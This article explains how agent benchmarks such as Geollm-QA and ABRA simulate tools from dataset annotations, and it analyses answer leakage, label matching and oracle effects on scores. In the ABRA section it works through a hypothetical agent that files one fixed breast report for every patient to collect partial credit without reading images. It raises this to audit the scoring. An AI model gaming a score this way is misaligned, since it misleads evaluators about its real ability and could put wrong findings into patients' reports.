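# Simulating Tool Responses from Ground-Truth Labels in Agent Benchmarks

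## How a dataset's labels become a tool's answers

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools as well as write text. The tools might include a laboratory system, a booking service or a program that finds objects in photographs. In many benchmarks these tools are not working software. When the agent calls one, the benchmark finds the annotations that fit the request in a dataset people have already annotated, and returns them as if a tool had produced them. A ground-truth label is an annotation that the benchmark treats as correct, such as a box around an aircraft or a recorded diagnosis. A label-based tool is a simulated tool whose responses come from these labels.

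A test runs as a loop, whether the tools are real or simulated. The agent receives a task in plain language and replies with a tool call, which gives a tool's name and some arguments. A controller program carries out or simulates the call and adds the response to the conversation. The agent reads the response and decides on the next call. The loop ends when the agent submits a final answer or runs out of turns, and a scoring program then compares the result with a stored solution. *ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for radiology agents, applies this strictly. Its agent starts with an instruction and a snapshot of the image viewer, has to fetch everything else by calling tools, and gets zero for the outcome if it never makes the submission call.

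### Why builders simulate tools

Real tools cost money and take time to run. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthTools* that online services require access keys and impose usage quotas and rate limits, and that their owners change or retire them. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) put the time for an evaluation at about 15 minutes with ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, and about 8 hours in a real sandbox.

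Benchmark scores should also stay comparable over time, which is hard when the tools are live services. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) re-examined ToolBench, a large benchmark built on public APIs (the interfaces through which programs call online services), and found that only 44.4% of calls still succeeded. The methods they re-ran passed fewer tasks than the original paper had reported. When they disabled a share of the working tools, pass rates fell substantially. *Firefly* (2026) notes that weather and stock services return different outputs for the same input over time, so scores can be hard to compare even when the tools work.

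Li and colleagues argue that some tool calls are unsafe to make during a test because an agent cannot undo deleting a file, sending an email or moving money. In medicine the obstacle is more basic. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) explains that diagnostic benchmarks rely on old records because real patients cannot come back for another examination each time someone tests a new model.

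The remaining reason for using labels is to keep the tool's errors out of the agent's score. *Evaluating Tool-Augmented Agents in Remote Sensing Platforms* (Singh, Fore and Stamoulis, 2024) tests whether an agent picks the right detector, images and object classes for a task such as detecting all airplanes at Mexico City airport. A real detector would miss some planes and report others that aren't there, and its mistakes would mix with the agent's. Singh and colleagues therefore use an oracle, a label-based tool that is always right, and attribute every remaining shortfall to the agent. This setup doesn't show how the agent copes with a tool that is wrong, and they leave the switch to real detectors for future work.

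### Four steps from label to response

The builder first chooses an annotated item, say a satellite image of an airport with five labelled objects, and writes a task about it. Next, the builder hides the labels: the agent gets the task and a list of tools, and the annotation file stays with the benchmark. When a request arrives, the benchmark selects the labels that match it. It then formats the selection as a tool response. One line covers the selecting and the formatting:

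R = format(filter(q, L))

L is the set of labels attached to the item. The request, q, consists of the tool the agent called and the arguments it supplied. These arguments name the target, which is what the agent is asking about, such as an object class, a laboratory test, or a record. The function *filter* takes q and L and returns the labels in L that match q, which may be all of them or none. The function *format* turns those labels into text or structured data of the kind the real tool would return. R is the response the agent reads.

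In the airport image, suppose L consists of three boxes labeled "airplane", one labeled "helicopter" and one labeled "storage tank". The agent asks the detector for "aircraft". A filter that compares spelling returns nothing, because no label reads "aircraft". Semantic filtering, which matches labels to the target by meaning, returns three boxes, or four if the builder counts helicopters as aircraft. The matching rule can therefore produce an empty response to a correct request, and the agent then reports that there are no aircraft.

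Formatting labels as tool output involves choices. ABRA has two oracle tools. One stands in for a program that finds nodules in chest scans. For a whole scan, it returns each finding's label, the range of slices it spans, a representative slice and a confidence score. For a single slice, it returns the nodule's outline in pixel coordinates, which the agent can pass directly to the annotation tool. The other stands in for a breast-imaging program and returns the affected side, the number of lesions, an assessment category, whether the tissue takes up contrast agent and, where available, the quadrant of each lesion. The dataset behind the nodule tool holds outlines drawn by radiologists, which don't come with a detector's confidence score, so the builder has to supply one.

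The benchmark's designers must also decide whether the tool should report that it found nothing, return an error or refuse when no label matches. These responses mean different things. For example, if an image has no ship labels, it may contain no ships, or the annotators may not have been asked to mark them.

Benchmarks often use the same L both to produce tool responses and to score the agent. In ABRA's nodule tasks, the consensus outlines supply the oracle's responses, and the scoring program compares the agent's annotation with those same outlines. This overlap is deliberate with an oracle, but in other designs it is a hazard because the code or model that writes the response can access the answer.

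### Other ways to answer a tool call

A benchmark can run real tools instead of simulating them. *LiveMCPBench* does this through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and tools. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) reports that most earlier benchmarks used simulated APIs because real interfaces were unstable. Real tools produce responses without labels, but using them brings back all the problems with cost, change and safety.

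*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a working database to test customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent reads and changes these records through 15 tools written as ordinary Python functions. The stored solution is a separate annotation that the agent never sees. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can only make either the return or the exchange, and asks how much each would save. The score is r = r_action × r_output, where both factors are 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would leave, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required figures, which are 54.04 and 41.64 in this task.

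In τ-bench, by contrast, the records exist independently of any one task's answer. A tool returns the order the agent asked for, and would return the same order if the task were different. Later versions keep this separation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that all tasks in τ³-bench share a single database, which its makers wrote separately from the task descriptions.

A benchmark with a working database can still have faulty tasks and tools. *J-tau* (2026) finds that τ-bench, despite revisions, still contains tasks that have no solution or no fixed correct outcome. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined a tool in the successor τ²-bench that adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, the tool checks that the line is active, but the code for that check had been commented out, and in their trial a suspended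 line received 40 gigabytes and an $80 bill. These faults come from how the benchmarks were built, not from giving the tool the stored answer.

The remaining alternative is to have a language model invent the response without labels. Castellani and colleagues generate 73,883 tools this way. A program checks the form of each call, then a model checks whether the call makes sense and writes a plausible result, using a description of the current state if the task provides one. When the simulator imitated tools with known behaviour from an existing benchmark, it matched the true output in 151 of 161 calls. Most invented tools have no true output to compare against. *Gecko* (2026), which also has a model write the responses, acknowledges this lack of ground truth and tests the simulation indirectly, by checking whether another model can still judge if a task succeeded. That judge recognised 96.7%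 of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated.

A tool that uses a language model is label-based if the content of its answers comes from labels. A model that is given a patient's file and words each test result from it meets this definition, while a model that makes up a hotel's room prices does not.

### Answer leakage

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) traces an older machine-learning notion of leakage to Kaufman and colleagues. They define it as information about the prediction target that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. It is hard to say what counts as legitimate for an agent, because agents call tools in order to learn things that bear on the answer.

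The real tool supplies the missing standard. Let Y be the scored answer, C everything the agent has read before the call, R the simulated response and R* the response the real tool would have given to the same request about the same item. There is answer leakage if, over many tasks, someone guessing Y does better with the simulated response than with the real one:

Pr(correct guess of Y from C and R) > Pr(correct guess of Y from C and R*)

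The comparison must cover many tasks because a single simulated result can, by chance, be more informative than the real one. Zhu and colleagues make this comparison for clinical benchmarks. They train classifiers only on real laboratory results, then compare how well these classifiers recover the diagnosis from real and from simulated results.

A useful response is therefore not necessarily a leak. In the τ-bench example, the order record lists the water bottle at 54.04, one of the two figures the scoring program looks for in the agent's messages. But a real shop's order system would also show the price, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and nothing has leaked. The agent still had to find the right order and understand that the price was the saving.

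By the same definition, an oracle leaks whenever the real tool would have made an error that affects the score, because the oracle is always right. This does no harm if the builder discloses it and readers take the score as performance with a perfect tool. But the score is too high as a forecast of how the agent would do with an actual detector.

### Realism

Realism is how closely a simulated tool reproduces the content, errors, gaps and format of the real one. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) set a strict standard of realism for their copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other office services. A copy *g* is equivalent to the real service *f* when f(q, S) = g(q, S) for every request q that the tasks exercise and every state S of the stored data. They argue that equivalence on all conceivable requests is unattainable and unnecessary.

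Most simulations don't fully satisfy that equation, often because their errors differ from the real tool's. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports that simulators built only from a tool's documentation tend to return generic error templates where the real server returns specific codes and formats. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that a simplification is harmless exactly when the interface discloses it to the agent. They contrast this with a clinical benchmark that returns a success message for every attempt to write to a patient's record but never changes the record.

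A tool that fully satisfied the equation could not leak, because R and R* would be the same. In a tool that falls short of it, a realistic response can still leak, and an unrealistic one may not. For example, an invented patient has appendicitis, and the diagnosis is the scored answer. The agent orders a white blood cell count, which often rises in appendicitis, but this patient's real result was a normal 9.1 × 10⁹/L. One simulator returns "white cells: normal". This is unrealistic because laboratories report a number, a unit and a reference range, but it gives the agent no more information about the diagnosis than the real report would have. Another simulator, with the diagnosis in its input, returns 16.8 × 10⁹/L with the reference range and a "high" flag. This looks like a real report, but a simulator that shifts results toward the diagnosis in this way across many patients leaks the answer.

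A test that judges only how a result looks can therefore miss a wrong value. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a prompt to have a model read a coding agent's conversation and judge whether the next tool result is real or simulated. Such a test would reject "white cells: normal", but it would probably accept 16.8, because only a comparison with the patient's actual record would reveal the error.

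### Where labels can enter

The most obvious place for the answer to leak is the tool's response. *Filter* may select more labels than the request covers, or *format* may include a field that the real tool does not have. If a language model is given the answer when it writes the response, it may slant the wording toward that answer or, as in the appendicitis example, the numbers.

Refusals and errors come from the same benchmark and can also reveal labels. If a detector rejects "submarine" and lists the classes present in the image, the agent gets that list without asking for it. If a laboratory tool replies that a test is not on file, the agent learns that the treating doctors did not think it worth ordering. An error message can even contain the correct value for the rejected argument.

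The last place is the task text and the tool descriptions that accompany it. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) distinguish a "response channel" from a "task channel" and argue that builders must check both, particularly when the same people write the task and define the correct answer. In clinical benchmarks, the case description often comes from a discharge summary, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues measure this text separately from the simulated results. Changes to *filter* or *format* cannot help here, because the agent reads the text before its first tool call.

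## Geollm-QA: satellite-image detections taken from annotations

Geollm-QA, published in 2024 by Singh and colleagues at Microsoft, is a benchmark for agents that help analysts search satellite images and map the results. Its detector is about as simple as a label-based tool can be. The agent chooses images and object classes, and the benchmark returns the boxes that annotators drew for those classes in those images.

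The agent works in a web application with a live map and 117 tools. The roughly 5,000 images come from three public datasets, xView1, xView3 and DOTA-v2.0, whose annotations cover 80 categories. Singh and colleagues made the 1,000 tasks by preparing 25 template questions and having GPT-4 vary them. One template is a request to find fishing vessels in xView3 images around Ancona with the YOLO detector and plot them on the map. In one variation, the targets are yachts around Barbados and the detector is RetinaNet. One task in ten has a false premise, such as a request to find Zeppelins around Atlantis with a detector called NoNet. GPT-4 also produced the stored solutions by solving each task with the platform's tools while people checked its work.

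Geollm-QA takes its boxes from the annotations whether the agent names YOLO or RetinaNet, even though the real detectors make different mistakes. An agent that names the wrong detector therefore gets the same boxes, and only a check of its tool calls can reveal the error. Singh and colleagues accept this to keep detector errors out of the agent's score, and Maksudov and colleagues use their radiology oracles for the same reason.

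The results show why Geollm-QA reports several measures. Detection recall is the share of the correct boxes that the agent's calls return. Task success requires the final state of the platform, including the map position and the data on display, to match the stored state. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to alternate reasoning and tool calls, had the highest recall, 96.73%, but completed only 33.39% of the tasks. The agent with the highest success rate, 34.99%, had a recall of 85.81%. An agent built on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 31.65% of the tasks with a recall of 71.17%. These models date from early 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the gap between the measures would arise with any model.

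Recall doesn't measure most of what can go wrong. It doesn't fall when the agent also searches images or classes that nobody asked for, and it isn't affected by what the agent does with the boxes afterwards. If the task is to plot the fishing vessels near Ancona, an agent that detects them all but forgets to plot them has perfect recall and still fails. Omitted tool calls like this made up more than half the errors Singh and colleagues counted for one of their prompting methods.

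### Matching the request to the class names

Singh and colleagues don't say how the oracle compares the class in a request with the class names in the annotations. GPT-4's instructions for writing the tasks included the datasets' category names, so many requests probably use them. But the agent words its own tool calls, and even the request for "all airplanes" needs a matching rule in xView1, which has no class of that name. The dataset has about a million objects in 60 classes, most of them grouped under seven parent classes (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, *xView*, 2018). The class table in *Seeing poverty from space, how much can it be tuned?* (2021) puts "small aircraft" and "cargo plane" under "fixed-wing aircraft" and lists "helicopter" without a parent class.

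In an invented example, an image has three boxes labelled "fixed-wing aircraft", two labelled "cargo plane" and one labelled "helicopter". If the agent requests detections for "airplane", the correct response contains the five airplane boxes and leaves out the helicopter.

The simplest filter checks whether the agent's term exactly matches a label, perhaps ignoring capitals and plural endings. No label is "airplane", so the filter returns nothing for that term. Exact matching is reasonable if the tool description lists all the dataset's classes and tells the agent to choose from them, as a detector with a fixed set of classes would require. Without that list, the agent has to guess the annotators' vocabulary.

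The builder can write a **synonym table** that lists which classes each word should retrieve. If "airplane" maps to both plane classes, the filter returns the correct five boxes. Anyone can read and correct the table, but it fails on every word the builder forgot, so a request for "jets" might return nothing.

With a class hierarchy, the filter finds the class named in the request and returns it along with all its subclasses. Once the builder has equated "airplane" with "fixed-wing aircraft", the filter includes the cargo planes automatically, and the total is again five.

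In xView, the hierarchy matters even when the agent uses the right name. Lam and colleagues told annotators to use a child class when they were confident and the parent class when they weren't. An exact search for "fixed-wing aircraft" would therefore return the three planes whose type the annotators couldn't make out and omit the two they had identified. A search for "cargo plane" would return those two, but the labels don't show whether any of the other three are also cargo planes.

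The builder also has to decide which relations between words count as a match. *The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule based on WordNet, a database of English words linked by meaning. Two names are related if they are synonyms, if one is a broader or narrower term for the other, if one is a direct part, member or substance of the other, or if one contains all the words of the other in sequence. The paper uses the rule to discard names that are too close to a request, so a broad rule makes sense there. It would be too broad for filtering labels, because a request for airplanes could return boxes labelled "vehicle" or "wing". A filter for detections should accept only synonyms and narrower terms.

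**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns each name into a list of numbers, a vector, so that names with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between the request's vector *u* and each label's vector *v*, and keeps the labels that reach a threshold τ:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ≥ τ

Suppose the similarity to "airplane" is 0.84 for "fixed-wing aircraft", 0.73 for "cargo plane" and 0.65 for "helicopter". The table shows what different rules return. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the five correct boxes that the filter returns.

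| Matching rule | Boxes returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Similarity, τ = 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Similarity, τ = 0.70 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Similarity, τ = 0.60 | 6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Synonym table or hierarchy | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.70 works here only because "cargo plane" happens to score higher than "helicopter". If the order were reversed, no threshold would return the right five boxes. A threshold that suits aircraft also may not suit ships. Reporting only recall for detections, as Geollm-QA does, hides the loose threshold's error, because recall stays at 1 despite the unwanted helicopter.

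**A language model as matcher.** The builder can also give a language model the request and the class names and ask which classes satisfy it. This method handles "jets" or "anything that flies" without a table, but a different model may decide differently. *AMIGO* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this effect in a related setting, where a vision-language model acts as the oracle and answers questions about a target image. When *AMIGO* replaced the model with another on a sample of questions, the share of "yes" answers fell from 43.2% to 37.7%, although overall agreement was high. Because there are only 60 class names, a builder can avoid the problem by storing each decision the first time the model makes it and having a person review the list.

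*EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) states its rule for partial names. Each of its 1,590 tasks gives the agent a short first-person video, for example of a shop, and tools for querying a database about what the video shows. An agent that has only seen a bottle on a shelf may not know the product's full name, so the search tools accept part of a name and can return every product that matches. The agent then has to work out which result is the bottle in the video.

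Plain text matching would easily make mistakes on xView's class names. A search for "car" would match "small car", but also "cargo plane", "straddle carrier" and "flat car", which is a railway wagon. Matching only whole words would exclude "cargo plane" and "straddle carrier" but still include "flat car". A search for "aircraft" would match "aircraft hangar", which is a building, and miss "cargo plane".

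Extra results do less harm if they keep their original labels, as products in a shop database keep their names. If the satellite filter returns six boxes and one is labeled "helicopter", the agent can drop that one, but it can't do so if the filter has renamed all six "airplane". The agent can't recover boxes that a strict filter leaves out, so a loose filter that shows the original labels is safer.

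### Requests that the labels cannot settle

Even with a perfect matching rule, the meaning of an empty list depends on the dataset's classes. xView's annotators had instructions to mark every object in its 60 classes that was at least about a fifth visible, so an empty list for "helicopter" is good evidence that the image has none. But xView has no submarine class, and an annotator who saw a submarine would probably have labeled it "maritime vessel" or left it out. An empty list for "submarine" is therefore almost no evidence that the image has none, and the tool should report that the class is unsupported.

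Benchmark builders who make up requests for absent objects can also be wrong about the absence. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) describes a test that pairs a description of an object with a different photograph, on the assumption that nothing in the new photograph fits. Several photographs in the pairs that a model accepted most confidently did contain a matching object. For these, a label-based tool would have returned an empty list, and the benchmark would have marked the agent wrong for disagreeing.

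Attributes that nobody annotated are even harder to handle. xView has a class for damaged buildings but none for damaged aircraft. When the agent asks for "damaged aircraft", a filter that must match the whole phrase returns nothing, which the agent will read as "no damage". A filter that ignores the unknown word returns all six aircraft in the invented image, including the helicopter, and the agent may report six damaged aircraft.

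The second behaviour follows from a formal definition in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021), which describes how to search labelled traffic recordings for scenes that fit a description written as a program. A label matches if each object in the description corresponds to a different object in the label and the two agree on every feature that both record. Features that only one side has, such as a car's colour, are ignored. This works for finding real footage similar to a simulated failure, because a few unsuitable scenes do little harm. But for an agent reporting on damage, ignoring the word changes the question. The tool could instead return the aircraft with a note that the dataset doesn't record damage.

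The labels can be wrong. At several stages of xView's development, experts labelled six sample areas and compared the annotators' boxes with their own. A batch needed a precision of at least 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.95 to pass, so up to a quarter of the sampled boxes in a passing batch could disagree with the experts. Singh and colleagues describe their oracle as 100% accurate, meaning that it agrees with the annotations. An agent that looked at the image and correctly rejected a mislabelled box would lose points.

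Counting questions are the most sensitive to the filter, because the length of the returned list is the answer. Asked to count the airplanes in the invented image, the agent answers 0 with exact matching, 3 with the strict threshold and 6 with the loose one. All three counts are wrong, though the agent made no mistake. How the benchmark scores them depends on where the stored solution came from. If a person counted five airplanes, the agent fails because of the filter. If the solution came from running the same tool, as GPT-4's solutions in Geollm-QA did, it may contain the same wrong count unless a human checker caught the error. If it does, the agent passes.

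Correct filtering makes counting easier than it would be in practice, because when the answer is five the agent receives exactly five boxes, while a real detector might have returned four or seven. The oracle can also mislead when annotators drew one box around several objects, which Lam and colleagues say happened with tightly packed buildings. A correct count can still lose points because Singh and colleagues compare the wording of answers with a stored text. They point out that "There are five airplanes" can score poorly against "This image contains 5 planes".

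### What a real detector returns

Labels and real detectors differ most clearly when the target is absent. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, tested Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any phrase as its target, on medical scans and images of diseased leaves and seeds. When they gave it phrases that matched nothing in the images, it still returned boxes. Even the filler text "lorem ipsum" produced several. The boxes were large, sometimes enclosing the whole image, and many had higher confidence scores than correct boxes for objects that were present.

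Mumuni and Mumuni trace this to how the detector's task is set up. Grounding DINO learns to match a phrase to the region it describes, on the assumption that one exists. When no small region fits, a larger one that covers most of the objects becomes the best candidate. The researchers kept boxes with confidence as low as 0.16 to 0.3, depending on the dataset, and a stricter cut-off would have removed some false ones. Discarding boxes above a certain size worked well, raising a measure of overlap with the correct regions from 0.10 to 0.83 on tomato seeds. They did not test satellite images, where targets are often small too.

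Other detectors differ widely in how often they report objects that aren't there. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on 4,400 forest photographs without people, using a list of targets that included "person". At a confidence cut-off of 0.25, GLIP drew false "person" boxes in every photograph, about 21 in each. OmDet-Turbo did so in 43% of them, Grounding DINO in 27%, and OWLv2 in none. A label filter would also return nothing for these photographs, so on this test it would imitate OWLv2 reasonably well but GLIP poorly.

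The same experiments show that real detectors perform differently on synonyms. Kim and colleagues measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed and false boxes. Replacing "person" with "hiker" lowered GLIP's score from 56.79 to 22.17, while replacing "clothes" with "garment" raised Grounding DINO's from 4.12 to 31.34. Semantic filtering would return the same boxes for both words in each pair. This is fairer to the agent, but it doesn't test whether the agent can find a word that works well, as it would need to with a real detector.

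Objects that the agent didn't ask about can also affect the response. Zhang and colleagues tested a large version of Grounding DINO on everyday photographs, asking for eight classes at a time. For every 100 objects outside those classes, it drew boxes over about 52 and labeled them as requested classes. In one photograph, it reported a vase as a bowl. The number fell to about 10 when they also gave it the names of other things likely to be in the picture but still allowed only the eight classes as answers. A helicopter reported as an airplane is therefore a believable detector error. But the loose threshold produces this error for every helicopter, while a real detector's mistakes vary with the image and the rest of the request.

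Descriptive requests cause their own errors. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* found that detectors given long descriptions often draw false boxes for single words, because they match individual words rather than the whole description.

That paper (2025) adds a processing step after detection to remove them. A request for "damaged aircraft" could thus return intact aircraft, or damage to something else. Damage often means that a part is missing, and *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) suggests that detectors are poor at detecting this. It tested three detectors on 452 photographs edited to remove a part of an object, prompting them with the part's name. None scored above 0.64 at telling the edited photographs from the originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

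Newer detectors handle absence better. Meta's SAM 3, which Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) present in *SAM 3*, estimates separately whether the target is in the image at all. The final score for a region is the product of two estimates:

score = Pr(target is in the image) × Pr(region matches, given that the target is in the image)

Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on a set that includes many names of plausible but absent objects, using a measure that penalises wrong judgements about presence. SAM 3 scored 54.1, a small version of Grounding DINO scored 3.3 and people scored 72.8. SAM 3 can also wrongly judge an object absent. According to *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026), the model sometimes locates a camouflaged object internally but suppresses the detection because its presence score is too low. An agent using SAM 3 would therefore have reason to try again after an empty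 response, whereas an agent using an oracle never does.

### How far real tool errors spread

How much an oracle hides depends on how often real tools mislead an agent. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 1,229 runs on three satellite benchmarks, EarthBench, ThinkGeo and TerraLogic. Like Geollm-QA, *ThinkGeo* (2025) tests agents that call tools on satellite images, but its tools actually run. In one example from *RSure-Agent*, the agent had to measure the area of small vehicles. The tool that outlines objects included a swimming pool, so the agent received an area of about 507 square metres, with no sign of an error, when the accepted range was 29 to 36.

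The three reported rates are shares of tasks, not of tool calls. The first is the share of all tasks in which the agent uses at least one tool finding in its reasoning. The second is the share of those tasks in which at least one finding is wrong even though the tool ran normally. The third is the share of tasks with a wrong finding in which the agent adopts it and gives a wrong final answer consistent with it.

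| Benchmark | Tasks using tool findings | Of these, with a wrong finding | Of those with a wrong finding, error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

Multiplying across each row shows that a tool error ended up in the answer in about 17% of all tasks on EarthBench, 35% on ThinkGeo and 33% on TerraLogic. Some of these tasks might have failed anyway. The figures also can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because the agent on EarthBench used GPT-5 and the agents on the other two used the older GPT-4o. One wrong finding is enough to count a task, so long tasks have more chances to be counted than short ones.

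Liu and colleagues then had the tools return evidence with each finding, such as outlines, confidence scores and the settings used. A separate call to the same language model checked this evidence against the image before the agent could use the finding. This lowered the share of errors that reached the answer by 21.3 to 25.9 percentage points. Such a check would bring almost no benefit in Geollm-QA. The only errors left to catch there are in the labels, and the scoring treats the labels as correct, so an agent that verifies its detections would get the same score as one that accepts them all.

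Adding artificial errors to an oracle at the same rate for every task would imitate real tools only crudely. Liu and colleagues used past runs to estimate how often a tool call ran properly and belonged to a task with a correct final answer. The estimate was 0.926 for detecting objects in counting tasks and 0.321 for detecting changes between images.

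## ABRA and RadABench: radiology with perfect and real tools

Every agent in Geollm-QA gets its detections from the oracle, so the scores don't show how much the perfect detector helps an agent. ABRA, which Maksudov and colleagues published in May 2026, includes two kinds of radiology task, each in two versions. In the oracle version, the agent gets a simulated detector built from annotations but can't access the images. In the image version, it gets the images but no detector. Maksudov and colleagues call the image version "real", but no version of ABRA includes a working detector that makes mistakes.

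The benchmark has 655 tasks of eight types, generated programmatically from three public datasets of chest and breast scans. The agent works in OHIF, an open-source medical image viewer, with 21 tools for jobs such as changing slices, adjusting contrast, drawing outlines and filing reports. An easy task might be to open slice 40 or look up the date of a study. In the hardest tasks, the agent must compare two chest scans of the same patient and find a lesion that appears only on the later one.

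Each run gets a combined score:

S = 0.20 P + 0.30 E + 0.50 O

P, for planning, compares the agent's tool calls with the reference trajectory, the sequence of calls stored in the benchmark as a correct solution. E, for execution, depends mainly on whether the calls succeed. O, for outcome, rates the finished work from 0 to 1. Because P and E together account for half of the combined score's weight, an agent can do the job badly and still get a middling score. For example, Mistral Large 3 has an outcome of 0.00 on outlining nodules from images but a combined score of 0.45. The comparisons below use only the outcome.

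### The two pairs of tasks

In the first pair, the agent outlines lung nodules, which are small round growths. Up to four radiologists had independently outlined each nodule in the dataset. Maksudov and colleagues combined these outlines by keeping only the parts that more than half of the radiologists had included. This left 22 nodules in nine patients.

In the oracle version, the agent asks the simulated detector for an overview of the scan and then for the outline on a recommended slice. It opens that slice and submits the outline. In the image version, the agent opens a slice, sets the contrast for lung tissue, looks at the picture and draws a circle, rectangle or polygon around the nodule.

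The second pair is about breast MRI reports in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images and grading how suspicious they look. With the oracle, one call returns all the fields that the scoring program checks, and the agent copies them into a form. Without it, the agent has to look through several series of images taken before and after a contrast injection and work out the values for those fields itself.

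| Model | Nodules, oracle | Nodules, images | BI-RADS, oracle | BI-RADS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
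| Gemma 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

On nodules, outcome scores range from 0.69 to 1.00 with the oracle and from 0.00 to 0.25 without it. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that these models can operate the viewer but can't read the scans. All ten models came out by April 2026, so newer ones may read scans better.

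The BI-RADS scores from images are much higher than the nodule scores. Maksudov and colleagues attribute this partly to guessing, since some values are far more common than others and a near miss earns partial credit. The assessment category counts for 0.30 of the score, the affected side for 0.25, the number of lesions for 0.20, enhancement (whether the tissue takes up contrast agent) for 0.15 and the quadrant for 0.10. A category that is off by one earns half its weight. If the record has no quadrant, the scoring program leaves that field out.

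An agent could earn partial credit without opening an image by filing the same report for every patient: left breast, one lesion, category 4, enhancement present. For a hypothetical patient with one enhancing category 5 lesion in the right breast and no recorded quadrant, this report would lose the 0.25 for the side but get 0.15 for the category, 0.20 for the count and 0.15 for enhancement. That is 0.50 out of a possible 0.90, or 0.56. "Enhancement present" is a safe guess because the dataset consists of breast cancer patients. Scoring this fixed report on all 50 patients would show how much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.64 came from looking at the images. Guessing doesn't work for nodules, because the agent would have to hit a spot a few pixels wide.

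### Copying the answer

The nodule score is based on intersection over union, the area that two shapes share divided by the area that they cover together. If A is the agent's shape and B is the consensus outline, then

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A covers 100 pixels, B covers 120 and they share 90, the union is 130 pixels and the IoU is 0.69. For a circle or rectangle, the scoring program divides the IoU by the best value that such a shape could reasonably reach, so that an agent doesn't lose points for drawing a well-placed circle. It leaves the IoU of a polygon unchanged.

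The oracle's outline is B itself, so an agent that submits it unchanged has A = B and an outcome of 1, whether or not it knows what a nodule is. The BI-RADS oracle likewise returns the reference values of the scored fields. These oracles give an agent more than the usual advantage over a fallible tool, because their responses are also the scoring targets. An agent that copied a real detector's outline would get only the score that outline received when compared with B.

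The oracle score therefore measures whether the agent finds the tool, calls it correctly and passes the result on. Finding the tool is easy, because the task text tells the agent to use the external detection model and lists the steps in order. All ten models called the oracle in every task that Maksudov and colleagues analysed, and they differ mostly in how carefully they copy its results.

Maksudov and colleagues checked this in 23 tasks with a nodule on one slice and 21 tasks where the agent had to outline a nodule on every slice it crosses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash copied every outline exactly. Mistral Large 3 copied the single-slice outlines exactly, but in 42.9% of the multi-slice tasks it left at least one slice without an outline. Gemini 3 Pro submitted nothing in 52.4% of the multi-slice tasks.

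Some alterations barely affect the score. Gemma 4 changed the coordinates in 43.5% of the single-slice tasks and 28.6% of the longer ones, but its outcome score was still 0.88, presumably because a slightly altered outline overlaps most of the original. Kimi K2.5 changed the quadrant in 62% of its breast reports. This lowered its score by only 0.06 because the quadrant counts for a tenth of the total, though a wrong location in a real patient's report could be serious. The rate of exact copies is a better measure of reliability than the outcome score and would be worth reporting in similar benchmarks.

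These figures also explain why Gemini 3 Pro has almost the same BI-RADS outcome with the oracle (0.58) as with images (0.50). It called the oracle every time but failed to file a report in 42% of the tasks, which accounts for its whole shortfall from a perfect score. The small gap between the two outcomes therefore doesn't show that the model reads breast scans nearly perfectly.

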